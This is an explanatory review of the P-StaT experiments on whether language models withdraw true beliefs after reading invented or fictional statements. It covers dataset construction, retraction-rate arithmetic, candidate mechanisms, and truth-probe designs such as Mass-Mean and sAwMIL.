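For example, a simplified chain could use pairs of letters from two real city names, Riga and Gary. After the pair "ga", the name ends once (Riga) and continues with "r" once (Gary), so each has a probability of one half. A chain that starts with "Ri" and continues past "ga" produces "Rigary", a new name made of letter pairs from the real ones. The actual chains used groups of three letters, or pairs for countries.

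Some of the results are real names, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad filtered them twice. They first compared place names with GeoNames and diseases with their own list, and dropped any drug name that a biomedical language model classified as a chemical. They then searched the web for the remaining names. For places and drugs, they also dropped a name if the search found a real one that differed by only a character or two.

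| Names | Generated | Left after first check | Left after web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 500 | 310 | 219 |
| Countries | 250 | 238 | 138 |
| Drugs | 500 | 315 | 243 |
| Diseases | 200 | 181 | 131 |
| Words | 4,000 | 3,305 | no search |

The invented words were checked only against dictionaries, so some could still be surnames, brands or foreign words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also paired the names at random. The 219 cities appear in 876 affirmative statements, an average of four each, so the set places a typical invented city in several countries.

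The second synthetic set tests whether spelling could explain a difference between the effects of synthetic and fictional statements. In the 16-model version, the letter-pair frequencies of the only synthetic set were almost identical to those of the True and False statements, while the fictional statements had a different profile. If synthetic statements disturbed a model more than fictional ones did, the reason might have been that the invented names look more like real ones. In the 21-model version, Synthetic (TF) keeps the letter-pair statistics of true and false statements, and Synthetic (Fi) copies those of fictional statements. If letter pairs explain the difference, Synthetic (Fi) should have the same effect as Fictional. If it has the same effect as Synthetic (TF) instead, letter pairs don't explain the difference.

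This rules out only short-range spelling patterns. Fiction also contains names like Emerald City, made of ordinary words that carry a meaning, and a chain of letters will rarely produce such a name.

### What counts as true under Θ

P-StaT writes a perturbation as Θ. Each Θ is a rule that says which Neither statements count as true. If N is the set of all Neither statements and N_Θ the part of it that counts as true, then

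label(s, Θ) = True, if s is true of the real world or belongs to N_Θ
label(s, Θ) = Not True, otherwise

N_Θ is empty at baseline (Θ₀). The Synthetic (TF) and Synthetic (Fi) perturbations each add one set of invented statements to it. The Fictional perturbation adds all the fictional statements, and Fictional (T) adds only the canonically true ones.

| Statement | Baseline | Synthetic (TF) | Fictional | Fictional (T) |
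|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mâcon is in France | True | True | True | True |
| Dharān is in Ecuador | Not True | Not True | Not True | Not True |
| Staakess is in Marbate | Not True | True | Not True | Not True |
| Staakess is not in Marbate | Not True | True | Not True | Not True |
| Quahog is in Rhode Island | Not True | Not True | True | True |
| Quahog is not in Rhode Island | Not True | Not True | True | Not True |

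The first two rows never change. The right verdict on Mâcon is "true" however Θ treats Staakess, so withdrawing it counts as instability.

The two Staakess rows are a weakness of the design. Under Synthetic (TF), a claim and its denial both count as true, so Θ does not describe any possible state of affairs. The full Fictional perturbation has the same problem, which Fictional (T) avoids by leaving out the canonically false half. The contradiction can also appear in a prompt. If the hundred statements before a question were drawn at random from all 1,752 synthetic city statements, about three claims would appear together with their denials. A careful reader of such a list might well become warier of the word "true".

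### One perturbation, carried out twice

In the prompt version of Synthetic (TF), the experimenter places 100 synthetic city statements before the question, which here asks about the sentence on Surat. The question stays the same and has three options: a) true, b) false, c) neither true nor false. Both b and c count as Not True. Dies and colleagues also recorded how much probability went to tokens other than these letters, but this does not affect the verdict. They repeated the test with 50 and with 20 statements to check that the results did not depend on the length of the list.

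The probe version starts by splitting the statements into a training set (about 55%), a calibration set for adjusting the probe's scores (20%), and a test set (25%). The split is the same under every Θ. Each statement stays in the same set as its negation, since a probe trained on "Riga is in Latvia" would otherwise have an unfair advantage when tested on "Riga is not in Latvia". This rule applies to pairs of names, so Riga can still appear in the test set with a different country.

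The experimenter then runs each statement through the model without a list in front of it and stores the activations. The experimenter trains one probe on these activations with the baseline labels, then changes the labels of the synthetic training statements from Not True to True and trains a second probe on the same activations. Both probes classify the same held-out true statements (625 for cities, 681 for medicine and 600 for words). A retraction occurs when the first probe classifies a statement, such as the Surat sentence, as true and the second does not.

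Each version also has a control called Noise, meant to show how much would change under a perturbation without fictional or invented content. In the probe version, Dies and colleagues generate random vectors, numbering a tenth of the dataset, and label them True. Each component has the same mean and spread as in the model's real activations. In the prompt version, the control is a list of true statements from the other domains, so a question about Surat might follow a list of facts about drugs and words.

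### Checking familiarity

P-StaT mainly compares familiar and unfamiliar Neither statements. Familiarity is how likely it is that an entity, or claims about it, appeared in a model's training data. Nobody outside the companies can look this up for most models, so Dies and colleagues estimate it from the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of a statement's object ("India" in the Surat sentence), averaged over all statements of a type. These are the values for two of the larger chat-tuned models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B.

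| Statement type | Cities, Llama | Cities, Gemma | Medicine, Llama | Medicine, Gemma | Words, Llama | Words, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.248 | 0.195 | 0.385 | 0.300 | 0.105 | 0.086 |
| False | 0.240 | 0.189 | 0.370 | 0.280 | 0.099 | 0.079 |
| Fictional | 0.182 | 0.192 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| Fictional (T) | 0.184 | 0.192 | 0.105 | 0.125 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| Synthetic (TF) | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
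| Synthetic (Fi) | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The True and False sets score almost the same because both include negated sentences. A model that knows geography should find "France" more likely than "Ecuador" after "Mâcon is located in", but "Mâcon is not located in Ecuador" is true and names the wrong country. Each set therefore contains correct and incorrect pairings of city and country in roughly equal numbers.

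The synthetic sets have the lowest averages for every model and domain, as intended, and their scores are close to each other. But the fictional statements are more familiar for cities than for medicine. For cities, their average is at least two thirds of the average for true statements in all 21 models, and in the chat-tuned Gemma 7B it is higher (0.159 against 0.141). For medicine, it is only about a seventh to a fifth of the average for true statements. With Llama 3.3 70B, fictional objects are almost nine times as probable as synthetic ones for cities but less than twice as probable for medicine. If familiarity is what keeps a model's beliefs stable, the gap between the Fictional and Synthetic perturbations should be much smaller for medicine than for cities.

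Fictional cities may also score high because the measure covers only the object of the sentence, which in the Quahog example is Rhode Island, a real place. Dies and colleagues chose the most specific region they could identify for each fictional city, and for a story set in the United States that may be an actual state. A model could then score highly even if the city never appeared in its training data. By contrast, both names in the synthetic statements are invented, and the medical fiction usually pairs fictional drugs with fictional diseases. Scoring fictional cities in real places separately from those in fictional places would show how much of the 0.182 comes from real place names.

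Fictional (T) has a similar problem. In medicine, its average for Llama is 0.105, compared with 0.064 for the whole fictional set, so limiting the perturbation to canonically true claims also makes it more familiar. Either change could explain a difference between Fictional and Fictional (T) in that domain.

### Are the two versions matched?

The prompt and probe versions use the same types of statement and the same definition of a retraction, and both test what happens to true statements when some Neither statements count as true. Otherwise, the two experiments are quite different.

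| | Prompt version | Probe version |
|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter changes | The text before the question | The labels used to train a probe |
| Does the model read the invented claims before the Surat sentence? | Yes | No |
| Activations for the Surat sentence | Change | Stay the same |
| Synthetic city claims involved | 100 | About 960 |
| Noise control | True statements from other domains | Random vectors |

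The second and third rows matter most. In the probe version, the model processes "The city of Surat is located in India" exactly as it did at baseline, and Θ affects only the probe. A retraction there means that a boundary drawn to put the invented claims on the "true" side no longer has the Surat statement on that side. This is evidence of how the model arranges true and invented statements relative to each other. It can't show whether reading invented claims changes what the model encodes about Surat, because the model never reads them together. The probe version came first. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), the original version of the study, defined stability as robustness to changes in the working definition of truth and measured it by how far a probe's boundary moves. "A change of definition" describes relabelling better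 than it describes a list of a hundred sentences about Norminsk and Staakess, which a model might treat as information, a story or irrelevant text.

A closer match would put the same words into the model's input in both versions and read the activations there. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) does something like this with single premises. It gives the model sentences of the form "Given x, P" and probes the result, so the premise x can affect the activations for P. But it uses a new probe, trained on conditional sentences with their own labels.

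The amount of perturbation also differs. A prompt contains 100 claims whatever their type, but relabelling applies to all the training statements of a type. Unless the sets are first cut to equal size, relabelling affects about 960 synthetic city statements and fewer than 400 fictional ones, so a larger shift under Synthetic (TF) could be due partly to the number of changed labels.

The two Noise controls also test different things. True statements about drugs show whether a long list of unrelated sentences can change an answer about Surat. Random vectors show whether a probe's boundary moves when it has to fit any extra group of points labelled True. The random vectors are probably an easy case, because they match real activations on each component separately but not in how the components vary together. They may therefore lie far from every real statement, where a linear probe can often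 fit them without reclassifying much else. Agreement between the two controls would be reassuring, but a difference would be hard to interpret.

Other researchers have used a wider range of controls. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares a model's representations of truth with and without added context, and uses four kinds of irrelevant context: random characters, random English words, random words arranged in grammatical patterns, and random wiki text. An experimenter can compare these to see whether an effect requires only extra length, or also real words, grammar or meaning. P-StaT's list of true statements covers only the most meaningful end of that range.

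The Synthetic and Fictional perturbations differ both in familiarity and in whether their claims are recognisably made up, and P-StaT's letter-pair control does not separate these two differences. A model that recognises Quahog can also recognise that a sentence about it comes from fiction, and it may keep fiction apart from geography. Nothing marks "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" as fiction, so a model may treat it as a fact about an obscure place.

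Two additional sets of statements would help. One would attribute the invented claims to a nonexistent novel, making them unfamiliar but plainly fictional. The other would use real facts absent from the model's training data, such as events after its training ended. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest material from after training as a more natural test of gaps in a model's knowledge, and say that their synthetic statements need further validation as a substitute for it.

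## How many correct answers do models withdraw, and how should they be counted?

P-StaT scores a model by comparing two sets of statements. Let T be all the true statements in the test, B₀ the ones the model classes as true at baseline, and B_Θ the ones it classes as true after a perturbation. Retractions (R) are the statements in B₀ that are missing from B_Θ, and expansions (E) are the reverse:

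R = B₀ \ B_Θ
E = B_Θ \ B₀

Suppose T has five sentences, which place Surat, Mâcon, Riga, Bissau and Dharān in the right countries. A model accepts the sentences about Surat, Mâcon and Riga at baseline, but after a list of invented cities it accepts only those about Surat and Bissau. It has two retractions (Mâcon and Riga) and one expansion (Bissau).

Each rate divides the number of changes by the number of statements that could have changed in that direction:

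retraction rate = |R| / |B₀|
expansion rate = |E| / |T \ B₀|

In this example, the retraction rate is 2/3 and the expansion rate is 1/2. The model changed its verdict on three of the five statements, but the number it accepted fell only from three to two.

### Why the denominator matters

The 16-model version of the study, from January 2026, used a different denominator. Each model judged 625 true city statements with and without a list of synthetic statements, which gives 10,000 pairs of verdicts.

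| | True after the list | Not true after the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True at baseline | 2,503 | 3,629 | 6,132 |
| Not true at baseline | 567 | 3,301 | 3,868 |
| Total | 3,070 | 6,930 | 10,000 |

Dies and colleagues reported the 3,629 retractions as 36.3% of all the statements. But in 3,868 cases the model had never accepted the statement, so it could not withdraw it. The retractions are 59.2% of the 6,132 baseline beliefs, the cases where the model did accept the statement at first.

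The same correction changes the ranking of the three domains. The second row of the table below comes directly from the study, and the other rows are calculated from its published counts.

| After a synthetic list | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted at baseline | 61.3% | 41.2% | 40.4% |
| Retractions as a share of all true statements | 36.3% | 27.1% | 21.4% |
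| Retractions as a share of baseline beliefs | 59.2% | 65.7% | 52.9% |
| The same share if the two answers were unrelated | 69.3% | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Expansion rate | 14.7% | 13.2% | 27.9% |
| True statements accepted after the list | 30.7% | 21.9% | 35.7% |

Cities look the least stable when retractions are divided by all true statements, but medicine does when they are divided by the beliefs models held at baseline. Models retracted 2,952 of 4,491 baseline beliefs about medicine (66%), compared with 2,115 of 3,995 about words (53%). Dies and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt results mix changes of belief with the number of beliefs a model could withdraw.

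The first row suggests that many of the answers counted as "beliefs" here may be guesses. A model that picked one of the three options at random would accept about a third of the statements, and for medicine and words the models did only slightly better than that. If a model knew a tenth of the statements and guessed at random on the rest, it would accept 10% from knowledge and another 30% by luck, so three quarters of its baseline "beliefs" would be guesses. Real models don't guess this way, but the retraction rates for medicine and words probably include many answers that had little basis in knowledge.

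### Would random reshuffling look the same?

A model would appear to withdraw many beliefs even if its answers after the list were unrelated to its first answers. Its expected retraction rate would then be the share of all true statements that it does not accept after the list. For cities, this is 6,930 out of 10,000, or 69.3%.

The observed rates are 10 to 12 percentage points below this benchmark in all three domains, so the first answer helped predict the second, but only moderately. A city statement had a 41% chance of being accepted the second time if it was accepted at baseline, and a 15% chance if it was not.

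Even this modest link may exaggerate the stability of individual models, because the counts pool all 16. For example, suppose two models answer at random, one choosing "true" 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, both before and after the list. Out of 100 statements each, the first model would accept 90 and retract 9 of them, while the second would accept 10 and also retract 9. The pooled retraction rate would be 18%, far below the 50% benchmark for unrelated answers, even though neither model has any stable beliefs. Pooling can also understate stability if the models that accept the most statements at baseline accept the fewest afterwards. Calculating a separate benchmark for each model would avoid both problems.

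The instability also differed between cities and words. For cities, retractions outnumbered expansions by more than six to one, and the share of true statements accepted fell by half. For words, the models changed 38% of their verdicts, but acceptance fell by less than 5 percentage points because the 2,115 retractions were largely offset by 1,647 expansions. The city result looks like a general reluctance to answer "true". The word result looks more like the paraphrase tests, where many individual answers changed but average accuracy hardly did.

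A retraction rate alone does not show this difference, so it is useful to report the expansion rate next to it. In the 16-model version, for example, chat-tuned models tended to have more retractions under these prompts, and base models tended to have more expansions. The same pattern would appear if the base models had accepted fewer true statements at baseline, because they would have had fewer to withdraw and more left to accept.

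### Results from 21 models

The later version of the study added larger models and a second synthetic set. For its main prompt results, Dies and colleagues computed the share of baseline beliefs that each model withdrew and reported the median across models. These are the medians for cities and words.

| Belief context | Cities | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (TF) | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic (Fi) | 0.53 | 0.67 |
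| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional (T) | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The median model withdrew about half of its correct answers about cities after reading about invented cities, and about a quarter after reading about cities from fiction. A median weights every model equally, while a pooled rate gives more weight to models that accept more statements at baseline. So the fall from 59.2% in the earlier version to 51% here is not evidence that the newer or larger models are more stable.

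The rates for Synthetic (Fi) are good evidence against the idea that the letter patterns of fictional names kept beliefs stable. Synthetic (Fi) copies those patterns, so its rates should have been close to the Fictional ones if this were true. For cities they were almost the same as for Synthetic (TF), and for words they were even further from the Fictional rate.

The word results also suggest that something about the names besides their familiarity affects retraction. The two synthetic sets are equally unfamiliar by the study's own measure, yet their median retraction rates are 0.49 and 0.67. Perhaps an invented word that resembles Dothraki makes a list of definitions look less like English, but nobody has tested this.

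Fictional (T), which leaves out claims that are false within their own stories, produced fewer retractions than the full Fictional context in both domains. For cities, familiarity can't explain the difference, because the two sets have almost identical familiarity scores. A more likely reason is that Fictional (T) removes the contradictions between claims and their denials. The synthetic sets also contain such contradictions, so it is fairer to compare them with the full Fictional context. For cities, that means comparing 0.51 for the synthetic set with 0.27 for full Fictional, rather than with 0.17 for Fictional (T).

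In the earlier version, the gap between Synthetic and Fictional was smaller and varied by domain. These are the pooled retraction rates, again calculated from the published counts.

| Belief context | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 59.2% | 65.7% | 52.9% |
| Fictional | 42.6% | 59.6% | 45.5% |
| Fictional (T) | 40.0% | 61.6% | 46.0% |

Fictional contexts led to fewer retractions of true city statements than synthetic contexts did, and to more expansions in both the city and medical domains. Models accepted about 30% of the true city statements they had not accepted at baseline after a fictional list, twice the rate after a synthetic one. The figures for medicine were almost the same.

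### What should the baseline be?

These rates all compare an answer given after a long list with one given after no list, so a retraction could result from the prompt's length rather than its content. The Noise context, made up of true statements from the other two domains, addresses this, but only the 21-model version used it with prompts. Across the five contexts in that version, the synthetic lists often but not always produced the most retractions.

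An alternative is to use the answers given after the Noise list as the baseline. With B_N for the true statements accepted after that list, the rate becomes

|B_N \ B_Θ| / |B_N|

Suppose a model accepts 100 statements with no list. It accepts 80 of these after the Noise list and 50 after the synthetic list, with 45 statements accepted after both, and it accepts no other statements. The ordinary retraction rate is 50%. Against the Noise baseline, the rate is 35 out of 80, or 44%. Most of the instability remains in this made-up case, but with other numbers it could nearly disappear.

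The Noise list has a weakness as a control for the Surat question, because its sentences are about drugs and words and don't follow the pattern "The city of X is located in Y". The synthetic list differs from it in two ways, because its claims are invented and also follow that pattern. A list of true statements about other cities would follow the pattern without being invented.

### Which statements do models withdraw?

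Dies and colleagues also looked for patterns among the withdrawn statements. For each model and domain, they took the activations of the retracted statements and grouped similar ones into clusters. They tried many settings of the clustering procedure and kept the one with the highest score:

score = s − 0.25ρ − λ_tiny − λ_few

The silhouette score, s, measures how much closer statements are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, and ρ is the share of statements left outside any cluster. The penalty λ_tiny is 0.10 if any cluster has fewer than three statements, and λ_few is 0.05 if there are fewer than three clusters. For example, a solution with s = 0.60, a fifth of the statements left out and two clusters of at least three statements each would lose 0.05 for the statements left out and 0.05 for having too few clusters, and so score 0.60 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.50.

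They then gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 examples from each cluster and nearby statements that the tested model had not retracted. Claude named the cluster, described how the two groups differed and suggested why the examples from the cluster might be fragile. The researchers merged similar labels by hand.

Ambiguity, technical terminology and obscure concepts recurred across the domains. The city themes included places that are hard to assign to one country or category, and ambiguous place names. For example, Libya and Lebanon each have a city called Tripoli. The medical themes included treatments that were nearly correct or correct only with a qualification. The word themes included terms with several meanings, near-synonyms and unusual categories.

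These themes are plausible, but the method could hardly have found very different ones, because Claude was told to concentrate on the nouns and given ambiguity, multiple meanings, technicality, rarity and familiarity as things to look for. Claude could still report that a cluster had no clear pattern, and the comparison with nearby stable statements is a useful safeguard. A stronger test would have people or a model rate every true statement for ambiguity and rarity without knowing which ones were retracted, then compare retraction rates across the ratings. It should also control for the model's initial confidence, since an ambiguous statement may be retracted only because the model was never sure of it.

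The medical themes are another reason to doubt the counts. If a statement is only nearly correct, labeling it true may be too generous, and a model that stops calling it true has arguably improved.

### Why would invented claims change an answer about Surat?

Dies and colleagues explain the results mainly by familiarity. In their January 2026 version, they wrote that familiarity governs stability, and in the later one they wrote more cautiously that the two are systematically associated. The domain differences give some support to the idea that familiarity protects beliefs. The fictional and synthetic sets differ much more in familiarity for cities than for medicine, and in the 16-model counts, the gap in retraction rates between Synthetic and Fictional is 17 points for cities but only 6 for medicine. For words, the gap is 7 points, and the difference in average probability between the two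 sets is about as small as in medicine. But the fictional words are several times as probable as the synthetic ones, so if the ratio matters rather than the difference, the gap for words should have been larger. Three domains are too few to settle whether the difference or the ratio is the right measure.

Even if the association is real, it shows only which lists have the largest effect, not how a list about Staakess changes an answer about Surat. At least three mechanisms could cause that change, and unfamiliar names could strengthen any of them.

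**Imitation.** Language models often continue patterns from examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested how far this ability could override the normal meanings of words. They gave models examples with reversed labels, such as positive film reviews labelled "negative", and then asked for the label of a new review. Across several tasks of this kind, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with fully reversed ones, so it usually followed the examples. Smaller models changed their answers much less and rarely did worse than chance.

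Google's PaLM models, tested in the same study, fell as low as 31% with reversed labels. The versions that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions never fell below chance, so this training made the models less likely to abandon a label's usual meaning. All these models are now several generations old, and the study is mainly of historical interest. It treated following the prompt against prior knowledge as an ability that emerges in larger models, whereas P-StaT counts something similar as instability. The two cases differ because labelled examples define a task, and a model that follows them is doing the task correctly, while a list of sentences about Staakess and Norminsk has no labels and defines no task.

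An unlabelled list may still disturb answers without teaching the model a new rule. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models given reversed labels on two sets of film reviews matched those labels 51.6% and 52.6% of the time, which is about chance. The examples disrupted the models' old answers but didn't teach them the new mapping. (The paper's other main result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible.) The P-StaT results for words are similar, with many changes in both directions but little change overall.

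In the Surat case, the model may be imitating the form of the sentences. After a hundred statements of the form "The city of X is located in Y", all about places that don't exist, it may treat the next one as another statement about a place that doesn't exist. Rewriting the list with a different sentence pattern would test this. If retractions became much rarer, the pattern would explain many of the original ones.

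Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for how such an effect might build up. They treat each example in the prompt as evidence for a hidden concept c, such as "the speaker is a narcissist". After N examples, the model's belief in c is

log [ P(c) / (1 − P(c)) ] = b + γ · N^(1−α)

where b reflects how likely the model found c before any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence and α determines how quickly additional examples lose their force. Belief rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. In their main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B read up to 128 answers given in the voice of a particular character and then answered a new question. The full formula, which has another term for direct changes to the model's activations, predicted the probability of an in-character answer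 very well on data not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98. It fits averages better than single answers.

For P-StaT, c might be "these sentences are about made-up places". The figures below are invented, using γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5. They show the probability of c after lists of the three lengths that Dies and colleagues used.

| Starting point | 20 statements | 50 statements | 100 statements |
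|---|---|---|---|
| b = −4 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| b = −8 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The gap between the two rows is 0.39 at 20 statements, 0.75 at 50 and 0.48 at 100. If belief contexts work like this, the difference between a synthetic and a fictional list could depend heavily on list length, even when the same list always has the larger effect. Results at several lengths are therefore more informative than a check that the ranking stays the same. Extending this to P-StaT is speculative, because Bigelow and colleagues tested character traits and reversed sentiment labels, not factual statements, and their examples all included answers.

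A model may also think the list changes what the question means. Someone who puts a hundred claims about nonexistent cities before a question might want to know what is true according to the list. The list doesn't mention Surat, so "neither true nor false" would then be a sensible answer, and the model would have answered a different question without changing its belief about India.

Other research suggests that models misread questions in this way. In earlier tests, models corrected users' false beliefs instead of confirming that the users held them, which seemed to be a general weakness. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* repeated the test with nine models and 18 ways of expressing a belief, and found that the weakness shrank or vanished with some phrasings. It traced the errors to task confusion, in which models checked whether a claim was true when asked whether the user believed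 it. In P-StaT, a model would make the opposite mistake if it reported what follows from the text when asked what is true in the world.

This explanation could also account for part of the difference between the synthetic and fictional lists, since a model can set a list aside more easily if it recognises the names as fiction. But if models consistently took "true" to mean "stated in the list", they would withdraw nearly every real city and show almost no expansions, and neither pattern appears in the pooled counts. At most, some models read it this way some of the time. Adding "in the real world" to the question would be a simple way to find out how often. Huang and colleagues' one-sentence instruction to resist persuasion had a large effect, which suggests that such additions can matter a great deal.

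**Option bias.** The list might shift a model towards one of the three letters regardless of the question. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that models tended to overuse one label when answering multiple-choice questions about the same true, false and synthetic statements without any list. The chat-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, for instance, answered "false" too often. Rewording or shuffling the options also changed how well models did.

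A bias of this kind can cause retractions without changing what the model has concluded about any statement. Suppose the list multiplies the odds of option c ("neither") by 5 relative to the other options. A statement with baseline probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 for a, b and c now has relative weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.75, so the answer changes to "neither". A statement with 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 keeps its answer, because the weight of c rises only to 0.25. The model would therefore retract its answers to the statements it was least sure about, which might well be the ambiguous and obscure ones that the clustering picked out.

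A shift away from "true" in every model can't produce expansions, so it can't be the whole explanation. It fits the city results, which had few expansions, better than the word results. But if the list pushed some models towards "true" and others away from it, the pooled counts would include both kinds of change. Only results for individual models can rule this out.

The three mechanisms differ in what they predict outside the set of true statements, and each suggests a different check.

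| Mechanism | Expected change in the answer | Expected effect on false statements | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the list | From "true" to "neither" | "False" also becomes "neither" | Rewrite the list with another sentence pattern |
| A new standard of truth | From "true" to "neither", or to "false" if the model takes the list as complete | Many also become "neither" | Ask what is true in the real world |
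| Option bias | Towards the letter that the list favours | The same letter gains | Shuffle the letters |

The retraction rate counts "false" and "neither" together as not true, so it can't distinguish between the two kinds of retraction. In the Surat case, a model that switches to "neither" has suspended judgment, while one that switches to "false" now denies that Surat is in India. Reporting the two separately would require no new experiments, because the model always answers with one of three letters.

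### When is withdrawing a true answer an error?

If a user wants to know about the real world, the answer about Surat should not change, because the invented claims are not evidence about India. A retraction is then a mistake, even if an understandable misreading caused it. An assistant that became unsure about geography after a user pasted in a chapter of a fantasy novel would serve that user badly.

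The case is weaker when the model had no good reason for its first answer. Baseline acceptance was only about 40% for medicine and words, so many of the accepted statements may have been guesses. Replacing a lucky guess with "neither" turns a correct answer into an incorrect one, but it more accurately reflects what the model knows. Confidence at baseline would help distinguish lucky guesses from well-founded answers.

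Looking only at true statements also leaves out the effect on false ones. Suppose a model accepts 61 of 100 true statements and 30 of 100 false ones at baseline, and after the list it accepts 31 true ones and 5 false ones. If all 31 were among the original 61, its retraction rate is 30 out of 61, or 49%. But when it answers "true" it is now right 86% of the time (31 out of 36), up from 67% (61 out of 91). The list has made the model more cautious, and whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful it is to miss a true statement compared with accepting a false one. Losing half the correct answers would be serious for a search tool, but the extra caution might be worth it for a system that checks drug indications before a doctor sees them.

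Real models could just as easily become worse on false statements, for example by accepting more of them after a list of unsupported claims. The P-StaT datasets include more than 8,000 false statements across the three domains, written in the same sentence patterns as the true ones. Asking models about these after the same lists would show whether a model that stops saying "true" about Surat has become more careful or less reliable.

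## How does a probe read truth from a model's activations?

A probe reads a model's activations, whereas prompt-based retraction counts use only the model's answers. Probes with different designs can classify the same activation differently.

### Comparing averages

The simplest design is Mass-Mean, which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark introduced in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). The experimenter averages the activations of true statements (μ⁺) and of false statements (μ⁻), and subtracts:

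θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The constant β puts the cut-off halfway between the two averages. The example below uses made-up activations with two coordinates instead of several thousand.

| Statement | Activation | Score, trained on true and false | Score, invented claims added as "not true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surat is in India | (4, 3) | 4 | 1.5 |
| Mâcon is in France | (6, 1) | 12 | 11.5 |
| Dharān is in Ecuador | (0, 3) | −12 | −6.5 |
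| Bissau is in Congo | (2, 1) | −4 | 3.5 |
| Staakess is in Marbate | (4, 8) | 4 | −13.5 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | (6, 8) | 12 | −9.5 |

The true statements average (5, 2) and the false ones (1, 2), so θ is (4, 0) and β is −12. This probe separates true from false perfectly. But it gives zero weight to the second coordinate, and only that coordinate distinguishes the invented cities, so they get the same scores as Surat and Mâcon.

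If the experimenter adds the invented claims to the training data as "not true", the average of that class moves to (3, 5). Now θ is (2, −3) and β is 2.5. The new probe rejects both invented claims but accepts "Bissau is in Congo", although the activation for that sentence has not changed. P-StaT's probe version relies on this sensitivity to the training data when it changes the labels of invented claims.

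Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use a version of Mass-Mean that multiplies θ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot among statements of the same class. In the example, this correction changes the direction to about (1.17, −0.88). The probe then classifies all six statements correctly, though it only narrowly gets the Bissau statement right.

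### Three assumptions

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that most truth probes rest on three mistaken assumptions. One is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single axis. If K is what the model learned in training and φ is a statement, this means that

P(φ | K) = 1 − P(not φ | K)

They call a statement true if its support reaches a threshold, false if the support for its negation does, and neither if both fall short. A single axis could in principle represent all three classes. For example, with both thresholds at 0.8, a statement with a probability of 0.5 would be "neither" and lie between the true and false statements.

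In practice, a probe can place most invented statements on the true side or the false side rather than in the middle. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained the Mass-Mean probe on true and false statements about cities, then tested it on invented ones. It classed 79% of them as true in the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B, but 79% as false in the base Gemma 7B. So when such a probe classes an unfamiliar claim as true, that is poor evidence that the model accepts the claim.

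Probing also assumes that human labels match what the model has learned, which fails if, for example, the model never learned where Bissau is. The size of a score is hard to interpret too. Researchers often use a sigmoid function to convert scores to numbers between 0 and 1, so a score of 4 becomes 0.98. Doubling θ and β leaves every classification unchanged, but it raises that score to 8 and the sigmoid output to 0.9997. The output can't be read as a degree of belief unless someone has checked it against how often the probe is right.

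The remaining assumption is that the signal is at the last token. In one test, Mass-Mean scored a false statement 0.39 at its full stop, which counts as false. The text then continued to a final question mark, where the probe scored it 0.95, which counts as true. This matters less for sentences that stand alone, as the results below show.

### How sAwMIL works

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed a probe called sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning) to avoid these assumptions. It treats each statement as a bag of activations, one per token. For a probe that detects truth, a true statement is a positive bag, meaning that at least one token should carry the signal, while false and invented statements are negative bags, in which no token should carry it.

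Training has three stages, and the first and last use a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. In the first stage, every token in a negative bag should score −1 or lower. Nobody knows yet which tokens in a positive bag carry the signal, so the requirement applies only to the average score of the bag, which should be at least

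(2 − |B|) / |B|

where |B| is the number of tokens. This is the average if one token scores +1 and the rest score −1. For "The city of Riga is in Latvia", counting each word as one token, it is −5/7, or about −0.71. The SVM can break these limits at a cost.

The second stage uses this rough classifier to score every token in the positive bags. The setting η is the expected share of tokens that carry the signal. If η were 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of tokens would be candidates. A candidate gets a positive label only if it belongs to the part that completes the claim, here "Latvia". All other tokens get a negative label.

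This rule makes sense because an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones. The activations for "The city of Riga is in" are identical whether the next word is "Latvia" or "Estonia", so they cannot show whether the finished sentence is true. The argument is weaker for invented statements, because a model's activations could reflect that "Staakess" is unfamiliar before the sentence ends.

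In the third stage, the experimenter discards the bags and trains an ordinary SVM on the single tokens with their new labels. The whole procedure runs three times, to produce one probe that separates true statements from all others, one for false statements and one for neither. A softmax function combines their rescaled scores z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

For example, scores of 2 for true, 0 for false and 1 for neither give probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

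These are still not reliable measures of confidence, so sAwMIL adds conformal prediction, a method that compares a new case with labelled statements held back from training. For each possible label y, it computes how badly the label fits:

s_y = [1 − (p_y − highest other probability)] / 2

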